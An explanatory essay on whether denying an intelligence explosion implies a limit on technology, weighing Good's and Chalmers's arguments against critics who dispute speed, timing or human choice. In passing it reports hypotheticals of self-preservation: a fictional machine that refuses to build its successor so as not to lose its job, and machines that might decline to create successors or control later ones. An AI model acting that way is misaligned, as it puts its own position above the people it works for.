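# Does Rejecting an Intelligence Explosion Mean Claiming Limits on Technology?

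## What an intelligence explosion is and what denying one can mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI). The supposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. Most people who forecast an explosion expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable humans across most intellectual work. The idea goes back to the 1950s and still divides people who study AI. Some critics think superintelligence is impossible. Others expect it to arrive late or slowly, or think people will decide not to build it. All of these critics would say they reject the intelligence explosion, but they don't all reject the same claim.

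### Good's argument

Later writers quote the version of the argument that the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. He adds that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later quotations often omit.

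The argument is conditional. It starts from a machine that already exceeds every human and gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. Good supplies those reasons separately. He thinks it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also judges it "more probable than not" that the ultraintelligent machine will be built within the twentieth century. He notes that a machine able to design a better one might not do so, and mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that this machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

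*Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report on early neural networks, had already predicted an "explosion" once people could set a machine to designing a better one. Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave 1978 as a guess for the date. It also considered a possible ceiling on machine ability, which would leave machines very useful for information retrieval but uninspired at most other things. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, a judgement separate from his guess about the date. The years 1978 and 2000 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his timing but is very little evidence about whether machines have a ceiling.

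### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument with numbered premises so that opponents could see what they would have to deny. ("Singularity" is his word for the intelligence explosion.) He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows, with the qualification "absent defeaters" attached to every line.

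| Step | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence premise | There will be AI | "Before long": within centuries |
| Extension premise | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | "Soon after": within decades |
| Amplification premise | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | "Soon after": within decades |
| Conclusion | There will be AI++ | "Before too long": within centuries, loosely understood |

Chalmers bases the equivalence premise partly on the brain, which he takes to be a machine that people will one day be able to emulate, and partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The extension premise rests on the claim that people will reach AI by a method they can easily improve. Having children is not such a method, because it produces human-level intelligence but parents cannot refine it until it yields geniuses. Programming and machine learning look more promising,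 since almost every program written so far could be improved.

The amplification premise restates Good's argument as a chain. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers, so it can make a system more intelligent than any they could make, and that system can do the same in turn. The chain holds only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

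A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. Since the argument applies only if there are no defeaters, someone who expects no superintelligence because they expect a nuclear war or a lasting worldwide ban on the research can still accept every line of the table.

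The periods are also much longer than the word "explosion" suggests. If the first AI+ took thirty years to lead to AI++, the amplification premise would be true. Chalmers chose the periods to be conservative, and says it would not be unreasonable to read "soon after" as "within years". He contrasts his timescale of centuries with the dates advocates had given: Good's 2000, the writer Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, 2021 from an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he later marked obsolete, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2030 for human-level AI. Writing in 2010, Chalmers would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. So a person could reject all the advocates' dates and still agree with Chalmers.

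The first critics to reply to Chalmers differed widely over his short argument. Uziel Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, summarised their commentaries, which a philosophy journal had gathered. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is a machine anyone could emulate, which removes Chalmers's main support for the equivalence premise. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, attacked the extension premise by arguing that none of the proposed methods is reliably improvable. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, thought that each gain in intelligence might improve design ability less than the one before. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises, but held that long-run economic trends give more reason to expect human-level AI soon than Good's recursion does.

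### Five claims in one forecast

The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, breaks up the forecast in a different way, as a set of nested questions. Is a superintelligent machine possible? If so, will humans build one? If they do, will the takeoff be hard or soft? Each question arises only if the answer to the one before it is yes. With the steps that Good and Chalmers add, a typical forecast of an intelligence explosion contains at least five claims:

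1. Machines far more capable than any human are possible.
2. People will build the AI that starts the process.
3. Each generation of AI improves the next by enough to keep the process going.
4. The process is fast.
5. It happens by some stated date.

A forecast of this kind is true only if all five claims are true, so a person can think each claim likely and still think the forecast unlikely. If someone gives each claim a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the claims before it hold, the probability of the whole forecast is about 33 per cent.

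Three of these claims differ in kind. For example, a couple might want a piano in an upstairs room. "It will go up that staircase" is a possibility claim, a claim that something can or cannot be done at all. "Once the movers get here, they will have it up within the hour" is a speed claim, which concerns how fast things go after some condition is met. It would hold equally well if the movers came next year. "It will be upstairs by Friday" is a date claim. If the staircase is too narrow, the piano will not be upstairs by Friday. But if the piano is still in the hall on Saturday, that alone doesn't show that the staircase is too narrow. The movers may be slow or fully booked, or the couple may have changed their minds.

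Of the other two claims in the list, one is that people will build the starting system, which depends on their choices as well as on technology. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes what happens "by default", if companies pursue their short-term interests and social factors do not slow them down, and allows that powerful actors may coordinate to avoid the outcome. The other claim, about successive generations, concerns the size of each improvement, not the time it takes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next arrive sooner.

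### What "cannot" means

Possibility claims are also hard to interpret, because "cannot" has many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that use the word, each true for a different reason. For example, nobody can be both married and a bachelor, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature rules it out. One cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has yet built a plane that fast.

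The married bachelor is logically impossible. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a proposition as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Faster-than-light travel is logically possible, since describing it involves no contradiction, but it is physically impossible because it is inconsistent with the laws of nature. The quick trip to New York is possible in both senses, since a spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance in about twelve minutes. The trip isn't feasible with present means, but what is feasible changes when engineers learn something or someone finds the money.

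Something is possible in principle if logic, mathematics and the laws of nature allow it, regardless of what it would cost or when it could be built. Denying that a machine is possible in principle is a much stronger claim than denying that anyone can build it now, but people often use the same words for both. Good's 1965 paper describes something he thought possible but too expensive to build. He reckoned that simulating every neuron in a human brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than about a hundred million pounds.

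Two further senses from the encyclopedia's list cause confusion in this debate. The first concerns evidence. "Fred cannot be the killer" means that the evidence rules Fred out, and in the same sense "superintelligence is possible" means only that, for all anyone knows, it may come. Saying this requires no discovery about physics, and a critic who disagrees may simply think the evidence points firmly the other way. The second sense concerns rules, as when people cannot deduct their holidays under the tax code. If superintelligence were banned, laboratories could not build it in this sense, even if their engineers were able to.

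### False, improbable or unsupported

Even critics of the same claim may reject it in different ways. One may believe it is false. Another may think it improbable, with a one in ten chance, say, and so accept that it could well come true. A third may think the arguments offered for it are inadequate, without judging whether it is likely to come true. Similarly, nobody has good evidence that the number of trees in Norway is even, but that doesn't mean the number is probably odd.

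The philosopher David Thorstad expresses all three attitudes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, that low credence in it is appropriate, and that its defenders have not met their burden of proof. His premise linking the last two is that sustained growth of the required kind is an extraordinary thing to predict, so the prediction starts with a low probability and keeps it until strong evidence arrives. A reader who starts from a middling probability could agree with him that the arguments are weak and still be undecided. Going from low credence to the claim that the hypothesis is false requires further argument.

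Thorstad says his reasons for scepticism do not imply that the hypothesis is "physically impossible". He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

The difference between the attitudes also matters in practice. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of a singularity is reason enough to think hard about what form it might take. A critic who puts the chance at one in ten can agree, but one who is certain that the forecast is false has no such reason to prepare.

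### Which explosion?

The last ambiguity is in the word "explosion". The natural baseline is exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, whether short or long. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. Growth is faster than exponential when the relative growth rate keeps rising, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the one before. If the doubling times shrink quickly enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and the quantity goes to infinity by a definite date. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, that date is four years away. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has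 grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18.

Hardly anyone expects an intelligence explosion to reach a literal infinity. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the researcher Anders Sandberg (2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". One is infinite progress in finite time, which he notes few people, if any, find plausible. He complains that readers who confuse it with the other meanings dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) is also unsure whether anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Modellers expect their equations to stop fitting before that point. Ord also distinguishes growth to infinity from growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date, and argues that the finite kind is more likely. Critics are right that nothing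 in a finite world grows without limit, but people who forecast an explosion can agree with them about that.

Many writers mean something looser. Good explained in a note to the 1962 essay that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use the term for a rapid increase in AI capabilities, while Forethought's definition requires very rapid and accelerating progress that results in significantly superhuman AI. Some forecasts also estimate how large the speed-up would be. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten. Someone who thinks the ten-year version is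 improbable agrees with this forecast.

A critic could also truthfully deny that growth will be faster than exponential while expecting a change that most people would call an explosion. For example, AI ability that doubled every six months would grow only exponentially, but it would still increase a thousandfold in five years. A critic can also accept recursive self-improvement. Ord uses that term broadly enough to cover cases in which humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out, and he counts AI that helps write the code for new AI systems as a minor example that already exists.

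Suppose a critic takes an intelligence explosion to be a finite but very fast rise to superintelligence, and believes it will not happen. Must the critic also hold that some technology is impossible in principle, or that machine ability has a ceiling? Or can the critic grant that every machine in the forecast is possible and consistently expect no explosion?

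## The view that denying an explosion implies a limit

Some people think that anyone who rejects an intelligence explosion has to claim a limit on technology. They argue that the human brain is a physical object that natural selection produced without planning. People can plan, so they will eventually be able to build something that does what a brain does. It would be a strange coincidence if the brain were also the best thinking device that physics allows, so people will be able to build better ones too. Anyone who still expects no superintelligence, they conclude, must believe in some barrier that engineers will never get past, and ought to say what it is.

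Chalmers gives the most careful version of this view. He numbers his premises, which lets readers "assess the costs" of denying each one. In a later reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he says he only partly succeeded in getting sceptics to name the premise they reject. He counted seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics, and only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

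### Emulating the brain

Chalmers has two arguments that human-level AI is attainable, and he relies mainly on the one about brain emulation. To emulate a system, in his usage, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce the approximate patterns of its behaviour. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
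3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ of the body appears to fit that description. An opponent could say the brain is an exception, because a nonphysical mind influences it through processes that nobody could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't regard the matter as "entirely settled".

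The second premise rests on the claims that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating all of those processes in a machine is enough to emulate it. Some philosophers deny that any computer could reproduce human thought, but Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computer in the usual sense. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers may be able to use it too. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because for this argument he measures intelligence by outward behaviour. An emulation that wrote good physics papers would count as intelligent whether or not it was conscious.

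Several commentators object that intelligence also depends on a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers could put the machine in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. That would take more resources but wouldn't change the argument.

Without the words "before long", these premises are hard to reject. Unless dualism is true, the brain shows that ordinary matter can produce human intelligence, but it doesn't show that anything more intelligent is possible. Emulating a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer, so Chalmers does not think emulation alone would take AI past human ability. He suggests that emulated brains on fast hardware might help people find another method that would.

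### Evolution as a precedent

The evolutionary argument's premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence and that, if it did, people can produce AI before long. People should be able to produce intelligence much faster than evolution did because they have some foresight and evolution had none.

In his slides, Carl Shulman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If evolution can produce a feature, producing it takes no more effort than evolution used in total. It may be much easier for people, who have theories and plans. Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which modern civilisation can manage but evolution would have trouble creating.

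An opponent might answer that evolution had supernatural help, an enormously complex history that nobody could repeat, or extraordinary luck. Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to show where such an opponent disagrees. People who appeal to miracles or extreme luck must then reject the first premise, which he still finds plausible.

Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler objection in their commentary. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion. The inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had produced intelligence, just as they would if it happened almost everywhere. So the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers agrees that octopuses are better evidence, since their intelligence evolved separately from ours, but he now gives the evolutionary argument a secondary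 role.

This objection doesn't affect the existence proof, because intelligence is possible even if it evolved only once, by extraordinary luck. It does weaken the estimate of how hard intelligence is to produce, and so the support for "before long". The upper bound is also very loose. According to LessWrong, a discussion site, Bostrom and Shulman argue that computers would need more than a century of Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, to match the computation in the entire evolution of intelligence. People may find shortcuts, but then the date depends on those shortcuts.

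### Above the human level

Both arguments stop at human-level AI, so the case for superintelligence also needs the claim that humans are unlikely to be anywhere near the highest possible level of intelligence. Humans have a civilisation, so they have at least the minimum intelligence needed for one. McDermott, although a sceptic, agreed that it would be surprising if this minimum were also the maximum. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if the minimum were close to the maximum, because there are so many possible designs and evolution has tried so few of them.

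Machines that already outperform people are more direct evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that there is "no human ceiling", meaning that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable human at a task. It cites chess, where the best programs were rated 3643 in 2024 and the highest human rating ever was 2882. A player with that advantage would expect to take 98.8 per cent of the points. Its other example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist. AI has since produced important new mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic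 problems take to solve.

Each of these results shows that human ability is not the limit for one kind of task. To extend the point to all tasks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on the trend towards more general systems and on its authors' failed search for a principled argument that AI would stop at the human level. They admit that such an argument may exist, but the failed search is some evidence against it, since many people have wanted to find one.

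A machine might surpass us without having better ideas than ours. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He generally counts speed separately from intelligence, but thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us. Genewein and colleagues add that people can copy a digital system with everything it has learned, and that the copies can then share new experience. They think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count.

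Together these arguments make a strong case that superintelligence is possible in principle. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument for it, and no existing example proves it possible, as humans do for human-level intelligence. But a critic who calls superintelligence impossible needs a reason why no mind could be much more intelligent than a human.

### Harris and Russell

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, put this view to a general audience. Harris gave the talk at a TED conference in June 2016. He asks his listeners to imagine two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines, and behind the second they carry on. He thinks it would take something that destroyed "civilization as we know it" to put us behind the first door for good. He then turns to anyone who doubts that superintelligent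 AI is "possible, much less inevitable", and says they must find something wrong with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or, "likely", anywhere near one.

Harris adds that "the rate of progress doesn't matter", since any progress will eventually get us to superintelligence, so someone who expects it in three hundred years can accept all three assumptions. When people say not to worry because it is 50 or 100 years away, he calls their appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur", but he doesn't accuse them of thinking the machines impossible. He says only that we "risk" an intelligence explosion.

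Harris's argument has two weak points even as a case for "eventually". One is the second assumption, which concerns what people will choose. Harris supports it by saying that intelligence is our most valuable resource and that we have urgent problems to solve, and he thinks there is "no brake to pull". A lasting agreement to stop would be such a brake, and it needn't destroy civilisation. The other weak point is the claim that any progress is enough, because the argument requires gains that don't shrink too quickly. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, progress never stops, but the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first one.

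The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it is "foolhardy" to bet against human ingenuity, above all when humanity's future depends on the result. His example is Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, who told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the remark the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell says that some AI researchers now deny that their field can achieve its long-term goals, and compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the bus will run out of petrol first.

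Russell warns against betting against ingenuity, but he adds that he is "not saying that success in AI will necessarily happen", and in 2019 he thought it quite unlikely within the next few years. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020) recounts that when someone asked him when superintelligent AI would arrive, he loosely estimated that it would be within his children's lifetime.

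The Rutherford story is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, since it shows that a leading expert can call something hopeless the day before someone works out how to do it. It is weaker evidence about timing, because experts have also expected too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

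Russell makes the same distinction in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on the book. He objects to a report by a group of AI researchers which said that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". He leaves out the word "probably" and takes this as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible. He asks what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain", which is a fair question for anyone who makes the unhedged claim.

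Russell then gives a different answer to people who say that superhuman AI is merely too far off to worry about. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the preparations would take too long. He accuses only people who call superhuman AI impossible of betting against ingenuity. Others have made that charge more widely, including the AI Futures Project in its dispute with critics who call AI a normal technology.

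### Where the dates come from

Chalmers's full argument does have dates, or at least periods. He adds them in particular premises and gives separate reasons for them.

| Argument | What it supports without the time phrase | Where the time phrase enters | Reason for the time phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | People can build human-level AI | People will be able to emulate the brain "before long" | Progress in biology and simulation |
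| Evolution | Human-level intelligence is attainable | People can produce AI "before long" if evolution produced intelligence | Planning should be faster than blind selection |
| Extension | An improvable method that yields human-level AI will yield better AI | People will be able to extend the method "soon after" | New computing products soon make old ones obsolete |
| Amplification | A chain of ever better designers leads to superintelligence | "Soon after" is an addition to the conclusion | The designers will run on much faster hardware than brains |

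The claims about physics more or less imply that people will have the capacity to emulate the brain, but not that they will have it "before long", because physics allows many things that nobody will build for a thousand years. In his reply, Chalmers expects very good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for the body and its environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". A critic who doubled them would disagree with him about neuroscience but would still accept that the brain is a machine.

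The amplification argument shows the gap most clearly. Its conclusion is only that the chain of ever better designers will reach superintelligence. Chalmers points out that this omits "soon after", and that restoring it requires a further premise about fast hardware. He also shows how to count the generations. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase in some ability, and each generation multiplies that ability by *d*, the number of generations is the logarithm of 100 to the base *d*. For gains of 10 per cent, *d* is 1.1 and the number is 49. The same sequence of machines would take about four years if each generation took a month, and 490 years if each took ten years.

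Harris argues that generations could be short because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine only as clever as a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. That would be decisive if each generation required only thought, but if it also requires experiments or new chips, thinking may take up the smallest part of the time.

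Many current forecasters don't base their dates on brains or evolution. Genewein and colleagues, for example, extrapolate from spending on computers, better hardware and more efficient algorithms, which they estimate together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. This may be good evidence for an early date, but it is a different kind of evidence, and a critic can dispute it without making any claim about what is possible in principle.

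### "Never", "not soon" and "not explosively"

How much the critic has to hold depends on which of these three things the critic says.

An ability grows without bound if it eventually passes every finite level, even if it grows very slowly. An ability that rises by one point a century will pass a thousand points after a hundred thousand years. Superintelligence is a finite level of ability, so if AI ability grows without bound, AI will eventually reach it. Someone who says this will never happen must therefore hold that AI ability has a ceiling below superintelligence, that progress will stop, or that people will refrain from building it.

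Harris and Chalmers are right to press this point, and the last two options require the critic to assume more than it first appears. A ban that lasts fifty years supports only "not soon". To conclude "never" from a ban, the critic must expect it to hold for as long as anyone could break it, and Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. But even a permanent ban or halt, like Chalmers's other defeaters, leaves superintelligence possible in principle. A ceiling may also leave it possible if it applies to only one method, as it would if today's techniques reached their limit and nobody ever found better ones. Superintelligence is impossible only if the ceiling comes from logic, mathematics or the laws of nature.

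Someone can deny that an intelligence explosion will happen soon without claiming that there is a ceiling, that progress will halt permanently or that people will choose to hold back. The disagreement can be entirely about timing. In one exchange where neither side claimed a limit, Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence is growing anyway and would eventually reach any level. IQ scores, for instance, have risen by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this ignores time, because at that rate scores would rise only 90 points in 300 years, far short of superintelligence.

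Saying "not explosively" doesn't require a limit either, although people often express it as "never". *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections, quotes Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who studies the brain. If the singularity means machines that become extremely intelligent in a short time by designing one another, he says, "it will never happen", because machines need training in each field and training takes time. His "never" applies to the speed. Elsewhere in the collection he also says there are limits to how big and fast computers can get, but his objection about training doesn't depend on those limits.

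Chalmers reports a parody of the intelligence explosion argument that a teacher suggested to him. A superteacher is defined as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teachers can train other teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. He also suspects that the capacity of the human brain would limit the process. A doubter needs only the first point, and can therefore expect schools to keep improving for centuries without expecting a teaching explosion.

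Google DeepMind's researchers treat these questions separately in their planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists three assumptions and gives separate evidence for each: AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, timelines are uncertain, and improvement could accelerate. Genewein and colleagues likewise distinguish how smart machines can get in principle from how quickly they will get smarter. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but say that recursive improvement could explode, taper out relatively quickly or do anything in between.

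Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion are sometimes accused more broadly of thinking that technology as a whole will stop advancing. That doesn't follow even if they say an explosion will never happen, because technology can improve without end while a particular ability does not. Nobody will ever play noughts and crosses better than a program that already plays it perfectly, and engineers could keep making spacecraft safer and cheaper forever without making one that travels faster than light.

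Chalmers separates the ability that amplifies itself, which might be programming, from the abilities people care about, such as doing science, making peace or being happy. An explosion in the first leads to an explosion in another only if the two are suitably connected, and he finds such a connection more plausible for science than for happiness. Genewein and colleagues point out that superintelligence would still face limits on measurement and prediction, and that some experiments can't be sped up. They add that these limits don't settle whether it could cure ageing or restore the climate. So a critic could expect computers to keep improving forever and still think that none will forecast the weather a year ahead.

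## The view that denial concerns speed, timing or choice

A typical forecast of an intelligence explosion makes five claims, and only the first is that superintelligence is possible. Someone who denies the forecast is saying only that at least one of the five is false, and need not know which. Doubting any one of them is enough to reject the forecast, and doubts about the last four leave open the possibility of superintelligence.

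A critic might give each claim an 80 per cent chance of being true if the claims before it are true, which puts the whole forecast at about 33 per cent. The remaining 67 per cent can be divided according to which claim fails first.

| What goes wrong first | Chance |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is impossible | 20% |
| It is possible, but nobody builds the AI that would start the process | 16% |
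| Somebody builds that AI, but later generations do not improve enough | 12.8% |
| They improve enough, but slowly | 10.2% |
| They improve fast, but after the stated date | 8.2% |
| Nothing, and the forecast comes true | 32.8% |

She expects the forecast to fail, but she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is impossible. If she later learned only that the forecast had failed, she would raise that figure to about 30 per cent. Another critic might be certain that superintelligence is possible and still doubt the forecast more than she does. If he gives the claims about speed and date a 40 per cent chance each, and the two claims before them 80 per cent each, he gives the whole forecast about a 10 per cent chance.

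But multiplying probabilities can make almost any forecast look unlikely. Ten steps at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent, so a critic who wants a low number can get one by splitting the forecast into more steps. The method is fair only if the forecast needs every step and each probability covers all the ways that step could happen. Chalmers, for example, lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to human-level AI. With just two independent routes, each with an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent.

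### What could stop an explosion

According to Chalmers, an intelligence explosion needs an ability that feeds its own growth, such as the ability to design intelligent systems. Other abilities that people care about must grow along with it, and people or machines must actually use it. Any of these requirements could fail, and critics commit themselves to very different claims depending on which one they reject.

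| Obstacle | What a critic who relies on it believes | Is this a claim of a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in intelligence space | No possible mind is much more intelligent than a human | Yes, on every possible mind |
| Failure of takeoff | More intelligent minds are possible, but humans cannot create them | Yes, on what humans can create |
| Diminishing returns | AI can surpass humans, but each generation gains less than the one before | Only if the gains stop or add up to a finite total |
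| Abilities that do not rise together | Programming ability might explode while the ability to do science or make peace does not | No, since the other abilities may grow in other ways |
| Disasters and shortages | A war, or a lack of energy or money, interrupts the process | No, unless the shortage can never end |
| Unwillingness or prevention | People or AI systems choose not to build the next system, or stop others from building it | No |

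Only the obstacle in the top row would make superintelligence impossible in principle. A critic who relies on a failure of takeoff might think that human minds are at a local peak, where every small change makes them worse, although much better minds are possible. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because minds can vary in so many ways. Designers also don't have to move in small steps, since they can identify a promising design that is very different and build it directly.

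He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the first three obstacles. But he adds that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion. A critic who relies on diminishing returns therefore still has to consider what a somewhat more intelligent machine could do if it ran very fast.

Shortages are harder to classify. Most feedback loops in nature slow down because they run out of a resource, such as energy. Chalmers accepts that this could happen to AI, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. He admits that there is no clear line between lacking an ability and having one that circumstances prevent you from using. If a firm has plans for a bridge but can't get any steel, some people will say that it could build the bridge and others that it couldn't. Two critics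 who expect the same events can disagree in the same way about a shortage of chips.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion are motivational. People may become reluctant to continue as superintelligence gets closer, or governments may forbid the research. The machines may also decide that creating successors is not in their interests. A believer in the explosion could answer that one machine eager to build better ones is enough. Chalmers agrees if that machine comes first, but thinks existing machines may be able to control one that comes later.

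Whether a government would try to stop the research is a political question, and he also reports some evidence that it would not. The cadets and staff he spoke to at the US Military Academy at West Point mostly thought their government would not try, because stopping the research would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

### Critics who expect progress to continue

Several well-known critics of the forecast say explicitly that superintelligence is possible or that technology will keep advancing. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur" but expect it to take a very long time. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045.

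AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They think each of these is unlikely by 2045, and they attach that date to every step.

Their main reason is the "complexity brake", the idea that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. It sets this beside Kurzweil's estimate that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The complexity brake only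 slows progress, so someone could believe in it and still expect neuroscientists to fully understand the brain in 2300.

The argument is weak even as a claim about dates. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves give no measure of how fast brain science is moving or how far it has to go, so nobody can tell whether it will get there by 2045. Allen and Greaves also assume that writing the software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but engineers without that understanding have since trained systems that find new mathematical proofs.

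In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complains that Allen appears not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil says he wrote that book to answer several criticisms of his earlier work: Moore's law will end, software isn't keeping up with hardware, the brain is too complicated, and software inherently cannot reproduce some of the brain's capabilities. Only the last is a claim that something is impossible. Allen and Greaves come close to saying that the brain is too complicated, but they mean too complicated to understand by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, which reported on their article at the time, also described the debate as being about when the singularity will happen.

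The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected an even longer wait. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he calls the singularity "compatible with all known laws of physics" and says it might happen if humans survive long enough, but he doubts it will happen before 2045 or even 2300. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI will take many more centuries or millennia, though he allows for surprises.

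His reasons come partly from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly but have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for an easier question they would have to answer first, and he thinks AI has many such questions. He had also worked on a team that programmed robots to play football, where he learned far more about getting robots to pass a ball than about intelligence. He thinks a field isn't necessarily failing just because it isn't on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes.

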